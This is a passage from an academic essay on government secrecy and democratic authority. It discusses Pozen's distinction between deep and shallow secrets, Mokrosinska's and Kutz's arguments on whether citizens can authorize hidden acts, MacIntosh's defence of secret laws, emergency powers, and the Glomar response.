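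He finds a similar pattern in the United States Constitution. Congress makes laws fairly openly, and the president's officials may carry them out partly in secret. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser calls this arrangement "macro-transparency" with "micro-secrecy". Each chamber of Congress must also publish a journal of its proceedings, but it may leave out parts that it judges to require secrecy. This is close to the distinction that Gutmann and Thompson drew about two centuries later between a public policy and its secret details.

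Bruno accepts Thompson's rule that secrecy requires second-order publicity, and adds that secrets should be no broader than necessary and should rarely last forever. But he rejects Gutmann and Thompson's presumption in favour of openness, which makes secrecy an exception that needs a special defence. In his view, secrecy is common and often justified in democratic life, and each demand for disclosure needs a justification too.

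He also proposes three conditions for officials who deliberate behind closed doors. The public must normally know who takes part, officials must publish their final decisions promptly, and there must be time for public debate before they adopt a major proposal. The first condition fills a gap in the four clauses. Gutmann and Thompson's second clause requires citizens to know that a text is secret, but not who else is reading it. During the Trans-Pacific Partnership talks, for example, officials reportedly showed drafts to large companies but not to representatives of labour or to the public.

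Openness supports secrecy because people have more reason to accept a secret if they know its limits and expect an explanation later. Bruno argues that secrecy can also support openness. He thinks that legislators who can never talk privately will move their conversations to bars and coffee shops, get used to evasion, and end up hiding even the final decisions they ought to explain. Legislators may give a fuller account of their work afterwards if citizens openly allow them some privacy while they do it.

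Bruno's evidence comes partly from Ethan Bernstein's study of the world's second-largest mobile phone factory. When managers were watching, workers followed the official procedure for show and hid the tricks they normally used, which tended to lower productivity. The study supports the claim that constant observation encourages evasion. Bruno's argument also requires that people be franker after they have had some privacy, but the study doesn't show this, and he admits that this part is speculative. He also concedes that his argument may fail for security agencies, where a tolerant attitude could feed an existing obsession with secrecy. Gutmann and Thompson's presumption of openness seems safer for those agencies, because outsiders have the most trouble finding out whether their secrets were justified.

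## Secrets known to exist, unsuspected secrets, and how exactly a limit must be drawn

The distinction between deep and shallow secrets comes from the study of private disputes. In *Legal secrets*, the American sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele (1988) asked why courts make some people reveal what they know and let others stay silent. A house seller, for example, had to tell the buyer that the water was off for half of every day. A tobacco buyer did not have to tell the seller that a blockade of the local port, which had pushed prices down, was about to end.

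Marx's book review *Legal Secrets* describes a house that had no water from seven in the evening until seven in the morning. Someone who viewed it at noon had no reason to wonder whether the taps would run at night. But a tobacco merchant in a blockaded port knows that the blockade may end and that somebody may hear of it first, so he can ask around before he sells.

Scheppele called a secret shallow if the person it is kept from has at least some idea that there is something to find out, and deep if she has none. Pozen illustrates this with an employee whose boss has held a private meeting about her work. If she knows about the meeting, she can ask what people said or start looking for another job, but otherwise she can't protect herself, however vigilant she is. Scheppele concluded that the law should forbid deep secrets unless there is a compelling reason for them. Some deep secrets, such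 as a surprise party, are harmless.

### Measuring depth

Gutmann and Thompson applied the distinction to governments in 1996. Citizens who know that a secret exists can at least challenge the officials who keep it, whereas with a deep secret they are "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers". Pozen agrees, but he thinks a division into deep and shallow doesn't suit a government, because a secret may be shallow to one office and deep to another. He therefore treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it by how many people know that the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

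In Pozen's CIA example, only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know about the plot against a foreign prime minister. If the leaders told fifty more CIA officers, the secret would become a little shallower, because more people could leak it or let something slip. Pozen himself illustrates a shallower secret with a presidential announcement that the United States will remove the prime minister "by any means necessary" unless he gives up power, after which thousands of people start working out what that might involve. But the announcement also changes how much people know, so it doesn't isolate the effect of increasing the number of people who know.

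Telling three lawyers at the Justice Department might make more difference than telling the fifty CIA officers. The officers have similar training and aims and are used to keeping secrets. The lawyers' main job is to enforce the law, and an American executive order prohibits assassination. They would probably object, and if the CIA ignored them, they might complain to other officials. The public would know no more than before, but the plotters would have to defend their plan to people who don't share their outlook.

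Suppose a newspaper reports that the government is considering covert action against an unnamed foreign leader. Readers can't tell whether this means bribery, propaganda or murder. If the report adds that the plan is to kill him, they can ask whether that is legal, even though they still don't know who he is or when it would happen.

Timing matters because people can influence a decision only while it is open. If the CIA published the whole plan an hour after the prime minister's death, Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret. He accepts that officials sometimes have good reason to delay disclosure, but the secret remains just as deep until they disclose it.

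Pozen's final definition combines these measures. A state secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders can't learn about, check or influence what the group does. It is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something relevant and can partly estimate what it is. He gives no formula for weighing the measures against each other, though he suggests that the variety of people who know a secret often matters more than their number.

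### Why depth makes secrecy worse

Officials often say that they need privacy to speak frankly. Pozen accepts this but points out that it supports only shallow secrets. Everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases behind closed doors, and they seem to deliberate well enough. Hiding the existence of a discussion doesn't make officials any franker. It does keep people with useful knowledge from offering it, because they don't know there is a question to answer, and a small group of like-minded officials may confirm one another's mistakes.

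Pozen also describes a case where deep secrecy looks more attractive. The US Centers for Disease Control discovers an unfamiliar virus in one part of the country. Even a vague warning might cause panic and stigmatize the sick, so the agency stays silent while it investigates, and the virus turns out to be no danger to most people. The silence seems to have been right, but Pozen doubts that the agency, whose expertise is in viruses, has any special skill in weighing a possible panic against people's chance to protect themselves. It made that judgment alone, though it could have consulted the White House or Congress without alarming the public.

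Deep secrets also weaken consent. An official may believe that citizens would approve of what she is hiding, but she can't test this belief without making the secret shallower. Pozen doubts that even an explicit vote could authorize deep secrecy. He also argues that deep secrets undermine people's autonomy more broadly. Citizens support the plot against the prime minister through their taxes without knowing about it. And because they misunderstand why the prime minister died, they may misunderstand later events too.

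Depth may not even protect the secret very well. An official who disagrees with a deep secret has hardly any colleagues to persuade, far fewer than if the secret were shallow. Pozen thinks this may explain why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's secret surveillance programme.

### Disclosure that nobody has to request

Freedom-of-information laws do little to expose deep secrets, because people must be able to describe a record to request it. Courts have a similar limitation, since somebody has to know enough to sue. Pozen therefore prefers laws that require officials to disclose certain facts whether or not anyone asks.

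He suggests three ways to do this without exposing every secret. Congress can require officials to publish the types of action they take, their reasons and their legal authority, but let them withhold the details. It can require them to give the more sensitive information to its own members. It can also ask how they interpret the law, since what a president thinks he is allowed to do is a good clue to what he will do. The Bush administration concluded in a memorandum that laws against torture did not restrain the president in wartime, but the public learned this only when someone leaked the memorandum almost two years later.

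Pozen collects several proposals of this kind from other legal scholars. Neal Katyal would make the president notify Congress whenever he decides that a treaty doesn't apply to a conflict. Heidi Kitrosser would require a public notice whenever he changes or waives a published executive order. Dawn Johnsen and Trevor Morrison want the Attorney General to report each time he interprets a statute in a particular way to avoid a constitutional problem. A more ambitious proposal is for departments to keep an official register of their documents, as Sweden does, so that people would know which documents existed even when they couldn't read them.

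An official can break a reporting law in secret too. Pozen notes that an Attorney General might quietly interpret Johnsen and Morrison's reporting law so that it didn't apply to him. But he would be breaking a rule that Congress had written down, and would have more to fear if anyone found out. The harder problem is that Congress can't predict everything it will want to know. Very detailed requirements make officials spend their time writing reports that nobody reads, while very general ones may lead to reports that contain almost no information.

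### The problem of specification

To judge how deep a secret is, you first have to decide how broadly to describe it. Pozen calls this the problem of specification. If you describe secrets broadly enough, hardly any of them are deep. An employee who expects her boss to assess her at some point can't be entirely surprised by a private meeting about her work. Similarly, everyone knows that the president wants to defeat terrorists, so in a sense nobody can be entirely surprised by anything he does to defeat them.

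Two of Mokrosinska's examples illustrate the difficulty. She classes military research programmes as shallow secrets, because citizens know that they exist, and the Manhattan Project as a deep one. But the Manhattan Project was a military research programme. Americans in 1944 could safely assume that their government was developing weapons, though very few could have guessed that it was building an atomic bomb. Whether the secret counts as shallow or deep depends on which of these two facts is treated as the secret.

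Pozen has no general solution, but he thinks it helps to ask what people had reason to expect. Americans who supported the Second World War expected their commanders to choose targets in secret, so the choice of one German city over another was a shallow secret. They had no reason to expect radiation experiments on human subjects, an example he takes from Gutmann and Thompson. This test seems sensible, but it has the awkward consequence that a government with a bad reputation will have fewer deep secrets, because people who expect the worst are harder to surprise. Pozen notes that everyone in Stalin's Soviet Union knew that certain acts could lead to a labour camp, even though the authorities published no list of them. He classes this as an extremely shallow secret, but Soviet citizens could do very little with their knowledge.

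A government can exploit the problem by announcing its secrets in very broad terms. Five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that the administration would have to work "the dark side" and "spend time in the shadows". Pozen thinks this was perhaps the closest the administration came to giving notice of its new programmes of detention, interrogation and surveillance. Viewers learned that there would be secrets but could hardly have inferred that the CIA would run secret prisons abroad.

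To see how much precision is enough, return to the ruler who secretly opened a letter to stop a poisoning. Suppose that her city now has an elected assembly, which must approve any secret power, and that she can put one of these declarations to it:

| Declaration | What a citizen can predict | What she can contest | What the assembly can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We act for your safety." | Nothing in particular | Nothing, since officials can say this of any act | Only safety itself |
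| "We sometimes act in secret against people who threaten the city." | That officials have secrets | Whether the city needs secret action at all | All secret action or none |
| "We sometimes open private letters in secret to stop serious threats." | That officials may read her post | Whether opening letters is acceptable | This method, while allowing others |
| "Officials may open a letter if a judge finds evidence of a planned killing." | That letters about debts, love affairs or politics should stay closed | Any letter opened for another purpose or without a judge | The purpose or the standard of evidence |
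| The same rule, with these additions: "They may copy letters but not alter them or search homes. They must tell the writer within a year. The power ends on 31 August unless the assembly renews it." | Also which methods officials may use, and until when | Also a forged letter, a searched home or a letter opened in September | Any single term now, and the whole power again in August |

If the ruler promises only to act for the city's safety, no official can ever break the promise. The assembly can hardly vote against safety, so its approval authorizes nothing in particular. Admitting that secrets exist is an improvement, because people then know there is something to ask about. But citizens learn much more if the ruler names the method. They can then keep private matters out of the post, and the assembly can forbid the practice.

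Even then, "serious threats" could mean almost anything. Once the declaration mentions a judge and a planned killing, people can point to things the ruler might like to do but may not, such as reading a rival's letters before an election. A declaration sets a limit only if people can think of a tempting act that it rules out.

A citizen also needs evidence before she can complain. If officials open a letter she wrote and never tell her, she can't object that they had no judge's approval, however clearly the rule requires one. That is why the most detailed declaration requires officials to tell the writer. The expiry date makes the ruler ask for the power again after the assembly has seen how she used it.

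Precision also has drawbacks. Poisoners who know that officials may not search homes will talk at home instead of writing. Pozen describes how intelligence services piece together many harmless-looking facts to discover what an opponent is doing, and a detailed declaration gives them more facts to work with. But a poisoner would gain a lot from knowing which postmen cooperate with the ruler, and little from knowing that a judge must approve or that the assembly will review the power. Gutmann and Thompson similarly allow "particular secrets", about such things as sources and targets, but not "general secrets" about plans and goals. A government may have good reason to be vague about its techniques, but it has much less excuse for being vague about its purposes or about who approves and reviews what it does.

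### Limits that move

Suppose the assembly adopts the most detailed declaration. In July the ruler hears of a plan to burn down the granaries at night. The plotters don't intend to kill anyone, so the judge can't approve opening their letters, even though people may go hungry in winter. The ruler could ask the assembly to amend the rule, or she could say that this is an emergency and that the rule was obviously never meant for such a case.

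The second answer starts the process Mokrosinska warns of in her essay on the Blog of the APA, in which each unforeseen threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold again. After the granaries, the ruler might open letters to prevent a theft from the treasury that buys the grain, and then to prevent a strike by the men who cart it. Her longer article gives a real example. After the 2015 attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris, the French government used emergency powers that let police search homes and impose house arrest without a judge's prior approval. Two weeks later it used them against climate activists who wanted to protest at a United Nations summit.

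She adds an argument about torture from the legal philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon. They say that if the law permits torture in emergencies, officials will start to weigh it against other options in cases where they shouldn't consider it at all. The argument is more convincing for torture than for secrecy, because officials in any democracy regularly have to consider whether to keep something secret.

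The legal scholar Mark Tushnet (2005), in *Emergencies and the Idea of Constitutionalism*, made a version of the threshold argument about emergency law. As Mokrosinska reports it, he asks us to list every circumstance in which a government may suspend the law, and then imagine an emergency that isn't on the list. The government can say that this emergency is so pressing that it must suspend both the list and the procedure for changing it. A power that looks legally limited is therefore "actually unlimited emergency power". We can't rely on courts to stop this. Scheppele, writing on the law blog Balkinization (2023), describes courts that refuse to rule on whether there is an emergency, or that largely accept the government's word for it.

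One might object that if officials can ever recognize a real emergency, somebody should be able to write down how they do it. Mokrosinska answers, following Harel and Sharon, that cases covered by a rule would no longer be exceptional. They also argue that if we needed a second rule to tell us when the first applies, we would need a third for the second, and so on. But this argument seems to apply to ordinary rules too, and judges decide every day whether a rule covers a case without needing a further rule.

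Tushnet's argument is harder to answer. No wording can bind a government that may set the wording aside whenever it thinks this necessary. If the ruler's detailed declaration ended with "and whatever else necessity requires", it would limit her no more than a promise to act for the city's safety. Mokrosinska uses the same reasoning against Gutmann and Thompson, who accept necessary secrets if citizens can publicly debate whether the secrets are necessary. In her view, debate can't turn necessity into a source of authority. This is a good objection to a vote for whatever the ruler finds necessary, but a weaker one to a vote for opening letters on stated terms, because there the ruler's authority comes from the terms.

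Precise terms won't stop a determined ruler, but they make it easier to see when she has broken them. They also give the assembly something to amend. Adding granaries to the list may be unwise, but everyone can see the limit change and vote against it. Tushnet himself doesn't think emergency powers are beyond control. In *The Political Constitution of Emergency Powers* (2007), he argues that political controls can sometimes work better and faster than legal ones.

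Limits can also move over decades. Benjamin (2017), in *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, recalls that during the Cold War the legal philosopher Lon Fuller called government secrecy a "grim necessity", acceptable perhaps for funding research into a new weapon. But Fuller could imagine no emergency that would justify hiding a law that created a new crime. Benjamin believes secrecy has since become normal in American government. Some of her evidence, however, concerns private contractors and the central bank, whose secrecy doesn't generally rest on claims of emergency. This evidence supports the claim that secrecy has grown better than it supports the claim that appeals to necessity caused the growth.

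### Justified or merely vindicated

Suppose the assembly lets the power lapse, and in September the ruler learns of another plot to poison the wells. She opens a letter anyway and saves hundreds of lives. Most people would be glad that she did, and it seems pedantic to say only that she broke the rule. Mokrosinska deals with such cases by borrowing a distinction from the political philosopher David Owen.

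Justifying an action means giving reasons that were available when the person chose it. If those reasons are good enough, nobody has a valid complaint against her. Vindication comes later and depends on how things turned out. In *On Vindication in Ethical Life*, Owen discusses Bernard Williams's fictional version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family for Tahiti without knowing whether he can become a great artist. He becomes one, and on the whole has no reason to regret going. But his family can still complain that he abandoned them, because his later success did not change what he owed them.

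An action can be vindicated even when it fails. Claus von Stauffenberg tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed, and he and hundreds of others died as a result. Owen suggests that Stauffenberg did not necessarily have reason to regret the attempt, if part of his aim was to show the world that some Germans had resisted. Owen also stresses that these judgments are provisional, since later events can change how we see an earlier choice.

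So saving lives may vindicate the ruler, but it doesn't restore the authority the assembly had withdrawn. The person whose letter she opened may still have a complaint, and she can't cite her success as permission to open another letter in October. Mokrosinska leaves open how a community should deal with such an official. Courts might excuse her, someone might pardon her, or the public might judge her afterwards.

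Mokrosinska also changes the question slightly by asking whether a political community has reason to regret what its officials did, whereas Owen's Gauguin looks back on his own life. The city has to judge the ruler even if her own conscience is clear, and it can do so only if she admits what she did. If she burns the letter and says nothing, she may feel vindicated for the rest of her life without the city ever judging her. If she confesses but the city later discovers that she opened thirty other letters that month, it may reasonably change its mind.

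## Whether people can authorize what they may not know

When the city's assembly allowed officials to open letters, it approved a rule without knowing whose letters they would open. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz doubts that such approval is enough. In a 2009 article on secret law, he argued that citizens can't authorize what their government hides from them, and that secrecy therefore threatens the government's right to rule.

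### Kutz's objection

His argument runs as follows:

1. A government's act has authority only if citizens have authorized it.
2. Citizens can authorize an act only if they are able to endorse or reject it.
3. They can't endorse or reject an act that the government hides from them.
4. So hidden acts have no authority.

In *Why states have no right to privacy*, Mokrosinska (2018) quotes his reason for the third premise, which is that a citizen who doesn't know what the state is doing cannot see herself as "in harmony or in dissonance" with it. She can't tell whether she is paying for a policy she would hate or one she would admire.

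Kutz's main target is secret law. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines it as any legal authority that requires compliance but that the government withholds from the public. *Logically Private Laws* (MacIntosh 2018) lists American examples, including the criteria for putting someone on a drone kill list, presidential orders about interrogation, and secret treaties.

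Kutz has several complaints about such laws. Law is supposed to coordinate what people do, and a rule can't do that if they have never heard of it. Citizens also can't demand a change to a policy they don't know about. The third complaint, as MacIntosh reports it, concerns citizens' sense of who they are. If the public law forbids torture while a secret order permits it, citizens are wrong about what sort of country they belong to, even if they would have approved of the order. Finally, Kutz singles out second-order secrecy, which he calls "meta-secrecy". He thinks a state that hides even the existence of its secrets accepts no limits on its power, and so loses its legitimacy.

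### Authorizing a power instead of each decision

Mokrosinska rejects the second premise. In her view, citizens authorize a power to make decisions within certain limits, without having to endorse each decision. She bases this on the traditional idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning that it doesn't depend on the merits of each decision. Thomas Hobbes described a command as an instruction for which the speaker gives no reason except that he wills it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later coined the term "content-independence".

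Traffic law shows why people might want authority of this kind. Having everyone drive on the same side of the road matters much more than which side it is. Once parliament has chosen the left, even people who argued for the right have a reason to drive on the left. The political philosopher Daniel Viehoff makes a similar point about democratic decisions generally. People who disagree need a decision they can all follow anyway, and they would not have one if each of them obeyed only the decisions he thought good.

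A law loses its authority if it violates justice or equality, or if it was passed by a procedure that denies a minority equal voting power. Citizens can limit secrecy by specifying the policy areas in which officials may classify information and the conditions for doing so.

Mokrosinska then argues that if a decision's authority doesn't depend on its content, citizens can authorize it without assessing the content, and so without knowing it. She concludes that a decision can have authority even when citizens don't know what it is because the government won't tell them. They only need to know its pedigree, which means who made it and under what rules.

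Her example of the letter about your birthday party fits this argument well. Your request gives Smith the right to hide the letter, although you don't know whether he has planned a dinner or a trip to the sea. But if the letter turned out to be about selling your car, your request wouldn't cover it. You or someone you trust would have to read it to find out.

Thompson wanted second-order publicity, or publicity about secrecy, partly to make up for what citizens don't know about a policy, so that they could authorize it. Mokrosinska replies that citizens can authorize a policy despite this gap in their knowledge. If she is right, second-order publicity is needed for less than Thompson thought. She still wants it for accountability, although she thinks it solves only part of that problem.

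### The efficacy objection

Kutz's complaint about coordination leads to what Mokrosinska calls the efficacy objection. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, an authority tells people how to act, so it can't have authority over people it can't communicate with. A secret speed limit, for instance, would not slow anyone down.

She answers that many government decisions aren't instructions to citizens. A closed-door negotiation may lead to rules that citizens must follow, but it is not itself a rule. The instructions in a foreign intelligence programme are addressed to intelligence agents, who know about it. Hart accepted that some laws might guide only officials, and Raz accepted that secret laws are possible as long as someone knows their content some of the time.

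The restriction on access, by contrast, does tell citizens to do something, which is to leave the information alone. They can obey that instruction if the government labels a programme "classified", but not if it hides the programme altogether, because then they never receive the instruction. Mokrosinska concludes that democratic authority extends only to shallow secrets. Deep secrets also fail on accountability. So although she thinks authorization doesn't require citizens to know the content of a secret, she agrees with Thompson that they must know there is one.

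She applies this even to the Manhattan Project, whose secrecy the writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends as a matter of democratic survival. She compares it to breaking into someone's car to take an accident victim to hospital. Just as the break-in is still wrong despite its good purpose, a deep secret is still undemocratic even if a democracy's survival depends on it. In 2018 she allowed that such secrecy might still be "justified". In her later work, which uses Owen's distinction, she says only that it may be vindicated.

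The efficacy argument seems too narrow to give much support for allowing only shallow secrets, because it concerns the people a rule instructs rather than everyone it affects. An order about interrogation methods instructs only the interrogators, who can read it, so the argument gives no reason to publish the order, even though prisoners suffer the consequences. Nor does the argument apply to a government that hides a programme without claiming that citizens have a duty to stay away from it. The argument from accountability applies in both cases, and it is the better reason for the limit.

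### Not needing to know and not being allowed to know

The weakest step in Mokrosinska's argument is the last one, which infers that officials may stop citizens from knowing something because citizens don't need to know it. A member of a tennis club doesn't have to read the committee's minutes for its decisions to bind her, but it doesn't follow that the committee may lock the minutes away. Kutz's second premise required only that citizens be *able* to endorse or reject what the government does. A citizen who never reads a statute still has that ability, but she loses it if the government forbids her to read it.

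MacIntosh runs into the same difficulty. He says he is a law-abiding citizen who couldn't recite a single law of his country, and he infers that a law needn't be public to be a law. But he also mentions Lon Fuller's explanation that the public knows the law because a few people take the trouble to learn it and their knowledge spreads. As MacIntosh concedes, this can't happen with secret laws, because even the overseers who read them must keep quiet. When laws are open, citizens who don't know them get some protection from lawyers, reporters and opposition politicians who do. MacIntosh also suggests that people can usually work out what the law is by asking what it ought to be. This is plausible for murder, but much less so for electronic surveillance, where reasonable people disagree about what the law should be.

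Accepting content-independent authority also means putting up with mistakes. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes the legal philosopher Philip Soper, who observes that authorities expect obedience even when they are wrong about what people should do. That is easier to accept if people can discover the mistake and campaign to correct it. When a decision is secret, they have to live with its effects without that chance.

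Officials have authority only while they stay within its limits, so the content of a decision matters as evidence of whether they have. Citizens may not need to know whose letter officials opened for the act to have authority, but someone has to know, or nobody can tell whether the letter was about a planned killing or a love affair. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* accepts this and makes the state's authority conditional on ways to control officials and hold them to account, chiefly later disclosure and oversight committees. Mokrosinska's argument therefore doesn't show that citizens can authorize secrets that nobody except the secret-keepers will ever check.

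There may be a better way to reach her conclusion. The political scientists Bernard Manin, Adam Przeworski and Susan Stokes, whom she quotes, point out that citizens let their representatives make rules for them, including rules about access to information. On this view, citizens can authorize a decision to withhold information just as they authorize other decisions. But withholding information weakens their ability to judge all the other decisions, so it seems wrong to assume that a general right to rule includes the power to do it. It would be safer to require an explicit grant from the legislature that states what officials may keep secret and on what conditions.

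With that repair, Mokrosinska's position is close to Thompson's and partly answers Kutz. Citizens who have debated whether officials may open letters can see themselves as in harmony or in dissonance with the policy. They still can't do so with the opening of a particular letter, and Kutz might reply that the particular openings are what the government does in their name. But citizens don't follow every arrest their police make either, and most people wouldn't say the arrests lack authority as a result.

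### Voting for deep secrets

An explicit grant can't easily authorize deep secrets, and Pozen's three stages help to show why. Under the letter rule, the assembly votes in spring on how much openness to give up, officials open letters in summer, and the writers find out within a year and can complain. Suppose the assembly votes instead that the ruler may do things whose nature and existence nobody else will learn. Nobody can check what she is doing in summer, and people may never get to judge it afterward, because they won't know that there is anything to judge.

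Pozen calls public authorization of deep secrets "an abdication of collective agency" rather than a delegation of power. When you delegate a job, you have some idea what the job is. He doubts that people can rationally consent to future acts of which they won't have "the faintest understanding". He also cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that we can't defend a restriction as the people's own earlier commitment once it is unclear what they committed themselves to. Pozen also questions whether a statute permitting deep secrets could have clear enough limits to count as law.

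He compares such a decision to a vote to give up the right to vote. A majority that abolishes elections destroys the practice that gave its decision authority. The comparison is not exact, because a people that has authorized deep secrets still holds elections and can repeal the grant at the next one. But voters would have to decide whether to repeal it without knowing whether the ruler had used the power to prevent a massacre, to enrich her family, or not at all.

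The vote makes the secrets slightly shallower on Pozen's sliding scale, since everybody now knows there may be some. But people have learned only that anything might be going on, which is about as much as Cheney told television viewers in 2001. Pozen concludes that the remaining defence of deep secrecy is necessity, which justifies deep secrets as the lesser evil without claiming that anyone authorized them.

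### MacIntosh's defence of some secret laws

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks people can authorize even laws they would repeal if they knew about them. He calls a law "logically private" if it has to stay secret to exist, to work, and to be good and legitimate. If such a law became public, frightened or squeamish voters would get rid of it, and the people it was aimed at would evade it. Such a law need not be harsh. He imagines a president who secretly spends the defence budget on paying off terrorists and educating the country's enemies, because the public would insist on revenge. He also says the leaders of Canada's political parties long had a little-known pact to stop any bill to restore capital punishment. He heard about the pact from an old politics professor.

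MacIntosh's main argument is an analogy with the Greek story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens even though their song lured sailors onto the rocks. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship had passed. Voters who have just suffered an attack may similarly want security above all, but know they would lose their nerve if they saw how the government provides it. MacIntosh argues that if these voters let the president hide his methods, the hidden laws express their will, even though they would later vote against those laws.

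But Ulysses chose the ropes himself, could feel them the whole time he was begging for release, and was to be untied at a definite point. A voter under a secret law doesn't know that it binds her. The story supports something more like a public vote to leave certain methods undisclosed for a year.

MacIntosh admits that Americans said nothing of the kind after the attacks of September 2001. He relies instead on the Constitution, which arguably lets the president do what he thinks necessary to defend the country, and which Americans have not overturned. He isn't sure whether this counts as authorizing secret laws if Americans didn't foresee them. Changing the Constitution takes far more than a simple majority, so leaving it alone is weak evidence of approval. The law review article *Secret Law* (2018) proposes nearly the opposite default, a "clear statement rule" against secret law. Under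 a rule of this sort, courts assume that the legislature has not allowed something unless it plainly says so. Legislators who wanted secret law would then have to propose it openly and defend it.

MacIntosh also replies to Kutz that a country isn't necessarily hypocritical if it condemns torture in public and permits it in secret, because it may consistently believe that torture is wrong except in extraordinary times. He adds that even real hypocrisy might be useful if the public stance wins allies while rumours of the secret policy frighten enemies. This may be true, but it doesn't show that citizens agreed to be misled.

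MacIntosh's reply about meta-secrecy is stronger. A programme unknown to the public may still have limits, because judges, legislators and government lawyers may review it, and a new president may cancel it or punish those responsible. Kutz therefore seems to go too far if he thinks that hiding a secret's existence removes every limit. Still, two other critics of secret law, Julian Sanchez and Claire Finkelstein, doubt that these checks are very effective. Sanchez points out that a president can keep asking government lawyers until one gives him the answer he wants. MacIntosh replies that perhaps none of them will, but he concedes that some checks may come too late. *Secret Law* adds to these doubts by describing American courts as having effectively endorsed secret law and Congress as having done almost nothing about it.

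MacIntosh himself says that secret laws have a "half-life", because threats pass and the public may come to see them in better proportion. Leaders must therefore review these laws and distinguish a public that has lost its nerve from one that has changed its mind for good reasons. But people can't give their reasons for rejecting a law they don't know about, so leaders have to guess those reasons while reviewing a policy that they or their colleagues chose.

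At the end of the chapter, MacIntosh asks readers to imagine an angel who quietly arranges society for everyone's benefit. He suggests that if you would be happy about this, and even pray for it, then officials who secretly do the same are carrying out your will. Most people probably would be happy, but MacIntosh stipulates that the angel is good, just as de Lazari-Radek and Singer stipulate that the surgeon in their example is right. You have also asked for the angel's help only if you actually pray for it, as you actually asked Smith for a surprise. If you are merely the sort of person who would pray, the angel has only your hypothetical consent, and a superior intelligence that really did know better than you would have no more than that.

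### Dissenters, later generations and withdrawal

Suppose you are one of triplets. Two of you ask Smith for a surprise party, but the third hates surprises. He never consented, so the original birthday example can't explain why he should leave the letter alone. Content-independent authority might, since it is meant for people who disagree. According to the theories Mokrosinska draws on, citizens who lose a vote must obey because the procedure treated them as equals.

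Under an open law, however, the losers can watch how the law works, collect evidence against it and try to win over the majority. Someone who voted against letting officials open letters has a harder task, because she can't point to the innocent people whose post they have read. Members of a minority may also bear more of the burden, like the residents of the poor district where the police set up nearly every checkpoint. Mokrosinska accepts equality as one limit on authority, but the residents can't show that the police have violated equality without the list of locations. Dissenters therefore have an especially strong claim to published figures, to notice for the people affected, and to seats for the opposition on any oversight committee.

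People born after a secret power was authorized had no vote on it. This is true of every old law, and the usual answer is that they can read the law and repeal it if they dislike it. They can do the same with a secret power that is in the statute book, but not with one that nobody has told them about.

Long delays cause a further problem. According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Dutch law requires the government to declassify secret files after 25, 50 or 75 years. After 75 years, nearly everyone who granted the power will be dead, and most people who read the files will have had no say in it. Poland reviews its classified documents every five years, which gives the voters who allowed the secrecy some chance of seeing what officials did with it. The expiry date in the letter rule also helps, because each new assembly must decide again.

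Mokrosinska says that citizens can grant content-independent authority "but also withdraw" it. Another of MacIntosh's arguments would make withdrawal much harder. He supposes that enemies are less likely to attack a country if they know its people will back the president afterwards, whatever he does. But once an attack has happened, the people would rather trust their own judgment. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to make a commitment, it is rational to keep it. MacIntosh thinks this doesn't work, because after the attack people would gain by committing themselves to something else. He suggests that they should change their desires beforehand so that they want the president's decisions to prevail, which would leave them with no wish to uncover his secret laws.

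This might deter enemies, but it would remove the public's motive to find out whether the president deserved its support. It is hard to see how such people could withdraw their consent if he proved undeserving. A girl who was five at the time of the attack has neither made the commitment nor changed her desires, so it is unclear why the arrangement should express her will when she is old enough to vote.

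Even a well-informed public may be unable to withdraw its consent completely. If the assembly ends the power to open letters on 31 August, the ruler can stop that evening, but she will still have the copies she has made. An assembly that wants to be able to withdraw its consent completely should decide, when it grants the power, who must destroy the copies and who will check that this has been done.

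## When admitting that a secret exists defeats its purpose

Gutmann and Thompson's criterion requires officials to tell the public that they are hiding something. Sagar objects that this admission can itself do damage. He gives the example of a "black secret", whose existence officials will neither confirm nor deny because either answer could spoil the intelligence it protects. If a government says it has a source in a rival's cabinet, even without naming him, the rival will start looking for him and may have only twenty people to investigate.

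Giving reasons for such a secret therefore does some harm, and someone must estimate how much. Sagar expects the executive to make this estimate, as it already does for disclosing the secret itself. Officials who would rather not explain themselves can then say that an explanation is too dangerous. If citizens insist, officials can offer reasons too general to dispute.

Sagar's evidence is the budget of the American intelligence agencies. The Constitution requires the government to account publicly for its spending, but for half a century officials refused repeated requests for even the most general figures. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that publishing a single figure would immediately start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that descriptions of the agencies' activities would soon follow. When a campaigner sued for budget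 figures, a judge ruled in 2005 that the campaigner's belief that disclosure was harmless was "of no moment", because a statute gave that decision to the director.

The ruling also suggests a partial answer to Sagar. The director had the final decision only because Congress had given it to him, and Congress could change that. In 2007 it passed a law requiring the government to publish the total, and officials have since done so while keeping the breakdown secret. A legislature can decide in advance how much officials must admit, at least about secrets it can foresee.

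That won't help with the man in the rival's cabinet. For such cases, Pozen proposes that officials who can't tell the public should tell Congress, or failing that, other agencies. If they can't do either, they should at least argue the matter out inside their own agency. That way, the people who want the secret aren't the only ones estimating the harm an admission would do, although Sagar has doubts about overseers too. Pozen finds it less objectionable to hide a policy's existence if officials have clear legal authority and a narrow, uncontroversial aim, and if they admit what they did as soon as they can.

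### Neither confirm nor deny

Americans call a refusal to confirm or deny a "Glomar response", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA would not say whether it had any.

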